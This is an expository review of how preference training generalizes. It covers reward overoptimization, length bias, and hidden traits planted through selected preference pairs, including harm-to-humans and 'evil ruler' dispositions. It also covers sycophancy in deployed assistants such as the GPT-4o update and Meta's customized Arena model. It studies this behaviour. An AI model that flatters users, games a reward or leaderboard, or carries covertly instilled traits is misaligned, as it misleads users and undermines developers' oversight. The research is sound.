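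This reward model would have passed any ordinary test of ranking. It ranks 99.8% of random pairs of answers correctly, because it errs only when exactly one of the two is flawed. The flaw is harmless while it is rare but becomes serious when optimization makes it common. Testing a reward model on answers from before training will therefore understate the mistakes that training makes common.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than this kind of selection can. The KL divergence of best-of-1,000 from its starting model is at most 5.9, compared with 250 for the policy in Stiennon and colleagues' series. A stronger KL penalty or an early stop limits the damage, but developers can't tell from the reward when to stop. In Kutalev and Markoff's PPO runs, the updates stayed the same size after the reward levelled off but became increasingly random, and the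 model slowly deteriorated. Kutalev and Markoff stopped training when scores on outside tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge began to fall.

Too much DPO training can also make a model's answers worse. In Chen and colleagues' longer runs, win rates fell. Developers can detect this only by sampling new answers during training and having someone judge them.

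## Experiments on traits that preference data teach unintentionally

Preference training can also generalize too widely. If the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be longer or more flattering than the dispreferred ones, the policy may become wordier or more flattering on every prompt, even where annotators would not have wanted that. These differences range from easy to almost impossible to spot in the training pairs.

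### How much of the gain comes from length

Length is the easiest unintended feature to measure. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) compares the lengths of 4,000 answers from an SFT model with their scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Longer answers scored much higher. That alone doesn't prove the reward model is biased toward length, because longer answers may contain more useful information.

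DPO also makes answers longer, by 15%, 22% and 64% on three datasets in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). The 64% increase came on a dataset where the policy learned little about what annotators preferred, since its implicit reward ranked only 57% of pairs correctly.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces this to the loss, because longer responses have more tokens through which training can change the margin. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The total log-probability rises by 3 for a preferred response of 300 tokens and by 1 for a dispreferred response of 100 tokens. The margin therefore grows by 2β, although the policy has learned nothing that separates good answers from bad ones. SimPO avoids this by using the average log-probability per token. In the example, both averages rise by 0.01, so the margin stays the same.

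To find out how much of DPO's benefit is really length, researchers can compare answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measures the gain in win rate from adding DPO to TÜLU 2, an older family of open models, with and without matching for length:

| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain with matched lengths | Share of gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
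| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 68% |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | 79% |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points | 84% |

By this measure, length accounts for between a sixth and a third of the gain, and most of the improvement is real. The split is approximate because some good answers need to be longer, so matching lengths also removes part of their advantage.

### Corrections that move the problem elsewhere

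Many corrections estimate how much of a reward comes from length and subtract it. Earlier versions often assumed a linear relationship between length and reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits a curve with a small extra model. When the corrected reward model selected the preferred and dispreferred responses for DPO, the two differed noticeably less in length than with other methods, and benchmark results improved.

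But removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose a policy's short answers are usually confident and its long answers usually cautious. A length penalty that multiplies the odds of a short answer by four would also make confident answers more common.

| Kind of answer | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Long, cautious | 40% | 16% |
| Long, confident | 10% | 4% |
| Short, cautious | 10% | 16% |
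| Short, confident | 40% | 64% |

Confident answers rise from 50% to 68% of the total, even though neither the reward nor the penalty explicitly includes confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of side effect and demonstrates it in a real training run.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. Without a penalty, the policy's stated confidence and accuracy didn't change from before training. With a penalty, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly when it had to write the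 answer itself. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

The comparison with the unpenalized runs shows that the penalty caused the change, but doesn't fully show how. The policy may have started using confident wording as a new way to earn reward, or short answers may leave less room for caveats, as in the invented example.

Ordinary ranking tests would miss either problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on a fixed set of responses, even if the tester knows the true reward. The three differ only in what the trained policy then writes. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart, so the success of those corrections remains unproven. They recommend testing each correction on at least two policies,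 either by best-of-N selection or by further training, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length and correctness.

### Finding unintended preferences automatically

A developer can correct only the biases someone has thought to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) addresses this by extracting written principles that explain annotators' choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for features without specifying them in advance.

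The method converts both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complicated data with a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads pairs where a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

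The table shows some of the features that Movva and colleagues found. Prevalence is how often the feature occurs in the dataset.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Helps with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
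| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes eco-friendly options | −34 points | 13% |

Arena's users vote strongly against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, whereas Anthropic's annotators prefer a refusal when the request is violent or illegal. Developers who mix the two datasets may be training on contradictory labels.

Arena's preference against refusals could drastically reduce them. If refusals won 34.5% of comparisons with non-refusals, a gap of 31 points, the calculation from the joke example gives an ideal policy at β = 0.1 that refuses about 0.03% of requests, down from 16%. Real training won't reach this optimum, and a real reward would distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the push toward fewer refusals is worrying.

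Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find harmful examples in the Arena data and relabel them. Relabelling them improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering overall performance. RewardBench 2 measures ranking, so the gain doesn't show how much safer a policy trained on the relabelled data would be.

The features improved on chance in predicting preferences by about two-thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. They also matched 60% of the explanations that annotators had written for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features may only be correlated with what annotators cared about, but as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the preference.

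The way developers generate responses also determines which features a dataset can teach. The gradient-similarity formula implies that a feature shared by both responses in a pair cancels out. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people in many countries, the responses come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, the responses come from one model prompted for answers with diverse values, and they differ more in topic.

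### Selecting ordinary pairs that teach a hidden trait

Reading the preference pairs, or having a language model read them, reveals an unintended trait only if the trait is visible in individual examples. Earlier work on subliminal learning showed that a model can learn a trait that isn't visible in any single example. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained to imitate them also came to favour owls. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) produce a similar effect in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, using existing preference pairs instead of newly generated text.

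Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation, such as "You really love owls." A selector model then calculates the log-probabilities of both responses in every preference pair, with and without this instruction. Each pair gets the score

[log P(preferred, with instruction) − log P(dispreferred, with instruction)] − [log P(preferred, without) − log P(dispreferred, without)]

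In an invented pair of answers about household budgets, the preferred answer has a log-probability of −60 without the instruction and the dispreferred one has −50. With the instruction, the figures are −59.7 and −50.2. The gap between them moves from −10 to −9.5, so the score is 0.5. The instruction to love owls makes the preferred answer slightly more likely relative to the dispreferred one, perhaps because its tone is slightly more whimsical.

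Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, lists the remaining selection steps. The experimenters divide each pair's score by the length of its responses, discard pairs with negative scores and keep a chosen fraction of the highest-scoring ones. They also remove pairs directly related to the trait. They then train a student on the remaining pairs with DPO, without the system prompt.

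Before length adjustment, the score equals the DPO margin, at β = 1, of the selector with the instruction when the selector without it is the reference model. The student can therefore reduce its loss on the selected pairs by acting like an owl lover.

### Log-linearity: why budget advice can affect owls

Many other changes would also reduce the loss, so something must explain why the student learns the trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues' explanation is log-linearity. Imagine an enormous table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every possible prompt and response. Each cell contains the log-probability of that response under that system prompt. In principle, the cells could be unrelated to one another. In practice, as Syla and Li (2026) explain in notes on a lecture about the work, experiments on several language models found that a list of about 10,000 numbers for each row and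 each column is enough to reconstruct much of the table:

log P(response | prompt, system prompt) ≈ inner product of the row's list and the column's list

Changing the system prompt changes only the row's list. Adding the owl instruction therefore shifts that list in one fixed direction, which determines how the probability of every answer to every prompt changes. The budget answer and a story about an owl are linked because both have a component in that direction. The account also assumes that fine-tuning mostly changes the row's list for an empty system prompt and leaves the columns alone.

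A short calculation shows how weak links can add up. Suppose the difference between the two responses in each pair is a random vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. Its component along the owl direction is typically about 0.01 in size, and points towards owls about as often as away from them. In the tenth of pairs with the largest components towards owls, the average component is 0.0175. When many of these selected vectors are added, the total owl component grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the random remainder grows only with the square root of that number.

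| Selected pairs | Total in the owl direction | Total in all other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0175 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 175 | 100 |
| 25,000 | 438 | 158 |

Each selected pair reveals little on its own, but beyond about 3,300 pairs, the owl component is larger than everything else combined. Without selection, positive and negative components mostly cancel, and the owl component typically stays at about 1% of the total, however many pairs there are.

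In real preference data, the differences between chosen and rejected responses consistently reflect the qualities that annotators wanted. These qualities add up across pairs in the same way as a slight preference for owls, so the student should learn to be helpful as well as to like owls. But real datasets also contain many weak differences, both toward and away from owls. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, scored four public preference datasets with an owl instruction, and between 42% and 48% of the pairs in each had positive scores.

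Shetty (2026), one of the original researchers, presents a formal version in lecture slides. If log-linearity holds approximately and some further conditions are met, DPO on the selected pairs gives the student margins that correlate with those the system prompt produces. Margins don't measure how often the student will mention owls.

The theory also has a gap, because the scores are small differences between log-probabilities and an approximation that captures most of the table could still miss them. The Stanford slides end with the question of whether log-linearity explains the effect or something else does.

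### Which traits appeared, and in which models

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to select pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset for training assistants. Shetty describes keeping the top tenth of pairs and testing three kinds of behaviour.

When the trait was a favourite animal, the researchers deleted every example that mentioned the animal. They then asked the student ten general-knowledge questions, 100 times each, and counted how many answers mentioned it. One answer about personal finance included a warning about "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

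The language experiments used only English pairs, selected using an instruction to answer in another language. Students trained on these pairs still answered in that language. They must already have been able to write in it, so the training made them use it more often instead of teaching it to them.

The most worrying instruction described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. A student trained on the resulting pairs recommended punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives when asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom.

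The selected data also worked on students from other model families. By contrast, Anthropic found that the number sequences did not reliably pass animal preferences between models with different starting points. Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute their result to different models representing prompts and responses in similar ways, so that pairs that lean towards a trait in one model also lean towards it in another.

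A simpler possibility is that the pairs contain faint but meaningful clues that any competent language model can use. Feng and colleagues report evidence for this in a related experiment, where a teacher model with a strong preference for Catholicism answered ordinary instructions and a judge removed suspicious answers. About one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When the answers were regenerated and a different judge filtered them, students trained with the method that most restricted changes to the model named Catholicism about half as often as before. If ordinary preference pairs contain similar clues, the selected traits may be less hidden than they look.

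### Recovering the trait from the data

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) try to recover the instruction from the selected pairs. Their method, SALVE, leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a system prompt that lowers the DPO loss.

Searching directly through possible sentences is difficult, so SALVE first optimizes a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that replaces words in the model's input. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into readable text. Because the first text is often generic, SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, generating many candidates for each sentence and keeping those that lower the loss most.

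Hu and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 of Tulu 2.5's 740,000 preference pairs for sycophancy, and another 25,000 for wanting to harm humans. They trained five models on each set. DPO on the selected pairs increased the trait each set was selected for, compared with both the model before DPO and a model trained on random pairs.

They then ran SALVE three times for each model and set of pairs. An auditing model read each recovered prompt and guessed five ways behaviour might have changed, and a judge checked whether any guess matched the real trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three recovered prompts made the trait easy to guess. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost always scored near zero. One prompt from the harmful set described "a malevolent AI" whose purpose was to make others suffer.

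The recovered text also contained made-up details. One sycophantic prompt contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a claim to be very judgmental about carbohydrates. A developer who didn't already know the trait might struggle to tell which part reflected it. The method also searches for a single prompt, so it may capture only the strongest influence on a dataset. The random control shows that selection matters, but it doesn't rule out that a reader might have noticed many agreeable preferred answers among the sycophantic pairs.

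In separate experiments on number sequences, SALVE could recover the teacher's favourite animal from the data even when training on that data failed to change the student's preferences.

### A stronger penalty can strengthen the trait

Feng and colleagues studied which training settings bring out hidden traits. They expected that holding a student closer to its starting point, as a higher β is meant to do in DPO, might suppress these traits.

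They trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on preference pairs selected with the instruction "You really love owls", then counted how many of its stories contained owls. Before this training, the model put owls in 0.5% of stories. The table combines their findings on two datasets with a calculation of how much a pair's gradient has shrunk once the preferred response has gained 10 units of log-probability relative to the dispreferred one.

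| β | Margin | Weight left on the pair | Effect on owl stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.45 | Little transfer, or incoherent text |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.40 | The usual setting |
| 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.17 | Stronger transfer |
| 0.64 | 6.4 | 0.002 | Some or all of the increase lost |

Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the trait whether training updated the whole model or only a small part of it. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting a student favours simple solutions, making it more likely to learn one general shift towards owls that helps with most of the thousands of pairs, instead of a separate adjustment for each pair.

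The calculation suggests why the reversal occurred at 0.64. A modest change nearly satisfies the loss at that setting, so training may stop before the shift is large enough to affect stories. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The student's accuracy at ranking pairs it hadn't yet trained on, measured by implicit reward, rose as β increased from 0.04 to 0.16 and rose again at 0.64, even as the owls became rarer. A developer who tracked only this accuracy would therefore get no reliable warning about the hidden trait.

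### Why results on adapter rank disagree

The effect of another restriction, training only a low-rank adapter, is less clear. Many developers save memory by training this small addition to the model instead of changing all of the model's weights. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can have, so rank 1 is the tightest restriction.

In July 2026, a preliminary forum report by members of the same team described a student that wrote about owls more often as the adapter's rank increased. The student was trained with DPO on the top 5% of selected pairs from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. By November, Feng and colleagues had found almost the reverse. Wherever the trait transferred, low-rank adapters transferred it more strongly than full fine-tuning did. As adapter rank increased, the effect fell slightly on some datasets and stayed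 roughly flat on others. Both rounds used the same small OLMo 2 model and tuned the learning rate separately for each rank.

The rule for excluding damaged models may explain much of the difference. Low-rank adapters generally need higher learning rates, which can also make text incoherent. The July comparison counted only fully coherent runs, whereas the November one accepted a learning rate if at least 90% of stories were coherent. A stricter rule could exclude the learning rates at which low-rank adapters pick up the trait.

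The tests also differed. The July figure counted mentions of the animal in 100 answers to a single request for a short story. In November, the researchers used ten story prompts and a language model that also recognized owl species and hooting. The choice of test matters, because the July trend disappeared when the student was asked for its favourite animal in one word. Applying both exclusion rules and both tests to the same trained models would show which difference is responsible.

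In experiments with number sequences, an earlier group found that transfer peaked at middle adapter ranks and concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of adapters. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak with one shared learning rate, but it vanished when they tuned the rate for each rank. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, students learned the preference strongly at every rank and with full fine-tuning.

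The rank at which transfer is strongest may also depend on the trait. Feng and colleagues tested a hidden rule that made a model answer in French when a question contained a woman's name. This rule transferred most strongly at ranks 3 to 8, perhaps because it needs more independent directions than a fondness for cats.

These experiments searched for the learning rate that produced the most transfer. A developer would more likely choose the rate that performed best on held-out data. For two of the four animals in the number experiments, that rate left the student with little of the trait, so the headline figures probably overstate the risk in routine training.

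### Do neutral conversations pass on annotators' opinions?

All of these hidden traits came from data that someone had generated or selected to contain them. Researchers at Stanford tested whether models also pick up such traits when annotators from one country rate ordinary conversations. They took about 600 preference pairs from people in each of four countries: the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. All the pairs came from PRISM conversations that participants had started without instructions to discuss values or controversial topics. The researchers trained a separate copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each country's pairs, using DPO at β = 0.1, then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

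The results showed no reliable transfer of national opinions. All four models matched American and British opinion best, at about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. This general pattern is enough to explain why the American and British models matched their own country's opinions about 0.02 better than the average for the other countries. The British model also matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

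The evidence for differences in style was also weak. Three of 22 writing features differed reliably between the American and British models; for example, the American model used more colons. A classifier using these features identified the model correctly 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because 150 of the 290 answers came from the American model.

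This is a small study of a very small model, and it can't rule out a weak effect. Feng and colleagues used roughly 14,000 to 37,000 pairs from each existing dataset, all chosen for leaning the same way. Six hundred unselected pairs would need to share a much stronger tendency to produce a visible change. Developers can create such a tendency unintentionally if they label pairs by a fixed rule. Olmo 3's developers always preferred the larger model's answer, and Hu and colleagues cite the sycophantic agreement found after Olmo 3's DPO stage as early evidence of similar effects outside the laboratory.

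## Evidence from deployed assistants

Users give widely used assistants a far wider range of prompts than any experiment covers, so these assistants are good evidence of how finished models behave. They are much weaker evidence that preference training caused that behavior, because most of the companies that make them keep their preference data private and change several parts of training in each update. Researchers could link some of Olmo 3's sycophancy to its DPO stage, however, because its developers release the model from each stage of training.

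### InstructGPT beyond its training data

InstructGPT gave early reason for optimism about generalization to new prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 also received a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. Both figures include the benefit of SFT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained with SFT alone in 73% of comparisons, which is a fairer estimate of what RLHF added.

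About 40 contractors supplied the training labels and judged most of the results, so the model might have learned their particular tastes. To check, the researchers hired a second group who had labelled no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also trained reward models on labels from four of five groups of labellers. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set. The drop is small, but the new labellers came from the same hiring firms as the original ones, so these results are weak evidence about people with very different backgrounds.

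The claim that attracted most interest was that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and about code. Over 96% of the training data was in English, yet the model could write a French story about a time-travelling frog and explain what a list did in a piece of Python. The evidence is thin because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. They note that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages and that its explanation of the code wasn't quite right. GPT-3 already answered the same code question about half the time, so training at least partly made an existing behaviour more common.

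The researchers also listed failures. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. It hedged when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, and it did worse when an instruction contained several constraints. The researchers suspect that the model hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility, and that it accepted false premises because few training prompts contained any. If so, the preference for humility spread to questions where it didn't belong, and the model never learned a preference for correcting false premises.

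The toxicity results show that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions rather than to avoid toxicity. Its text was less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respect, about as toxic when the prompt gave no such instruction, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text.

To attribute InstructGPT's results in French and code to the preference data, an experimenter would have to remove French and code from both the SFT and preference data, train one model with SFT alone and another with SFT and RLHF, and score both models on several hundred French prompts and several hundred code prompts. Without the SFT model's scores, we can't tell at which stage InstructGPT learned to follow French instructions.

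### Sycophancy in assistants and their data

The best-documented failure of deployed assistants is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user expressed doubt, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently accepted the error, although they could name the real poet if asked.

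Developers had trained all five assistants with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as well as human feedback, so we can't tell from their shared sycophancy which stage caused it. Sharma and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, and used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers.

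When a user stated a misconception, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, each selected from 4,096 attempts.

Another of their tests separates the reward model's errors from the rarity of good answers. The researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one with the highest reward. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. A perfect selector, which takes a truthful answer whenever there is one, still ended up with sycophantic answers about 25% of the time, because the model never wrote a truthful one in those cases.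 In about another half of the cases, the model wrote at least one truthful answer, but the reward model scored a sycophantic answer higher.

Optimization against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Repetition of users' mistakes became less common under best-of-N sampling but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or an interaction between them drives an increase in sycophancy.

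More recent work complicates the story about annotators. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguish deserved agreement from inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim that calls for correction or qualification. They scored how agreeable the responses were in three preference datasets:

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap when a user's moral or interpersonal claim is invalid |
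|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The last column covers only those claims and gives the share of preferred responses that were more agreeable minus the share that were less agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which undercuts the simple account that annotators reward flattery.

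But as in the joke example, a weak preference in the data can still strongly affect the policy. Suppose each answer is either agreeable or not, and nothing else affects the labels. In Anthropic's comparisons, the agreeable answer wins 1.43 times as often as it loses, so the ideal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.43¹⁰, or about 35. For Community Alignment, the odds are multiplied by 2.7. Like the earlier calculation, this illustrates the risk of amplification and is not a forecast.

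The researchers ran a controlled experiment on AI judges, though they didn't train on these datasets. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a grading rubric that emphasized the value and another with one that emphasized its opposite. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

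After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement on a separate set of prompts averaged 39.9% when the rubric emphasized a selected value, 36.9% when it emphasized the opposite value, and 37.9% when it was neutral. The gap between the first two had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 and had the same sign for all 20 selected values, whereas 20 values chosen at random produced gaps in both directions. The effect is small, and the values were selected to produce it, but the rubric must be the cause because it was the only difference between the runs in each pair.

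Human preference data should be tested in the same way. Researchers could train copies of one model on equal numbers of Arena pairs, either including or excluding pairs where voters preferred the more agreeable answer to an invalid claim. They would then count how often the models agreed inappropriately before and after training, on subjects that the removed pairs didn't cover.

### The GPT-4o update

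OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

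The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

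Reweighting can do this even if neither signal changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the ratings add 1.5. Flattery loses 0.5 points overall if the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, but gains 0.25 if the weights are equal. If 10% of answers were flattering to begin with, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would flatter in fewer than 0.1% of answers under the first weighting and 58% under the second.

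None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, so they missed the problem. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it based on the user data. Those user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training, so they were poorly suited to revealing that signal's faults.

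Experimental evidence suggests that users would not have complained. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarizes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. Among 2,405 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again.

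OpenAI's account of the episode doesn't claim to prove that human feedback produces sycophancy, though the episode is often cited as proof. The company called its explanation an early assessment and named several changes made at once. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from preference pairs, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight training runs from the same starting model. Measuring sycophancy in the resulting models on prompts unlike those users had rated would show whether the ratings alone were enough to cause it.

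### Measurements from 2026 models

In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against Claude, twice the rate when they didn't.

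Anthropic built synthetic relationship scenarios from the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. For a stress test, Anthropic had models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved in the other domains.

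This is the most encouraging recent sign that such training reaches subjects it didn't cover. However, Anthropic writes that it can't attribute the gain to the new data without a counterfactual, since many things change between model generations. That would require a second Opus 4.7 trained identically but without the relationship scenarios. If that model gave equally frank advice about money and health, the improvement there could not be attributed to the scenarios.

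Such a test should also count needlessly discouraging answers, since a model can avoid flattery by disagreeing with everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic, but expressed a reservation about "wet blanket" responses.

Results vary widely between models and tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 prompts written to provoke inappropriate agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the prompt raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A low rate on prompts without a profile may therefore underestimate how often an assistant that remembers its user will agree inappropriately.

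The *Science* study measured something broader than the others did, which was how often a model approved of what users had done. According to Lee, 11 models approved 49 percentage points more often than people, who approved in 39% of cases. The figures from these studies aren't interchangeable, because each study chose its own prompts and definition. Differences between companies' models also don't show which training method works, since the models differ in almost everything else too. To test that, researchers would need models that were identical up to the preference stage, and would have to run them all on the same prompts with and without the profile.

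Refusal training also transfers unevenly across languages and input formats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and this warning applies to all such tests.

### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison reproduces, credited the Maverick model with a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta released. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the experimental version reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

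Arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. They wrote that Meta should have made clear it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The customized model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The released version then entered the same leaderboard in 32nd place (Tech Edition, *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*), behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AiNews).

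Meta explained that it had optimized the experimental version for conversation and that it tries out many variants. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that the submission had "Experimental" in its name.

The fall from second place to 32nd shows that the high win rate was weak evidence of how good the model that developers could download was, or how well it would do the work they might want from it. Llama 4 did poorly on long documents, for example, which a chat contest would hardly reveal. The two ranks belong to different models tested on the same population of prompts and voters, so the fall doesn't show a single policy failing on unfamiliar prompts.

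A test of transfer would compare the experimental version, the released version and their shared starting checkpoint, if they had one. It would use Arena's prompts alongside coding, factual questions and long documents, and judges would see some answers with the formatting and emoticons removed. If the experimental version led only among Arena's voters, and only with its formatting intact, Meta's tuning would have taught it little more than a style those voters liked.
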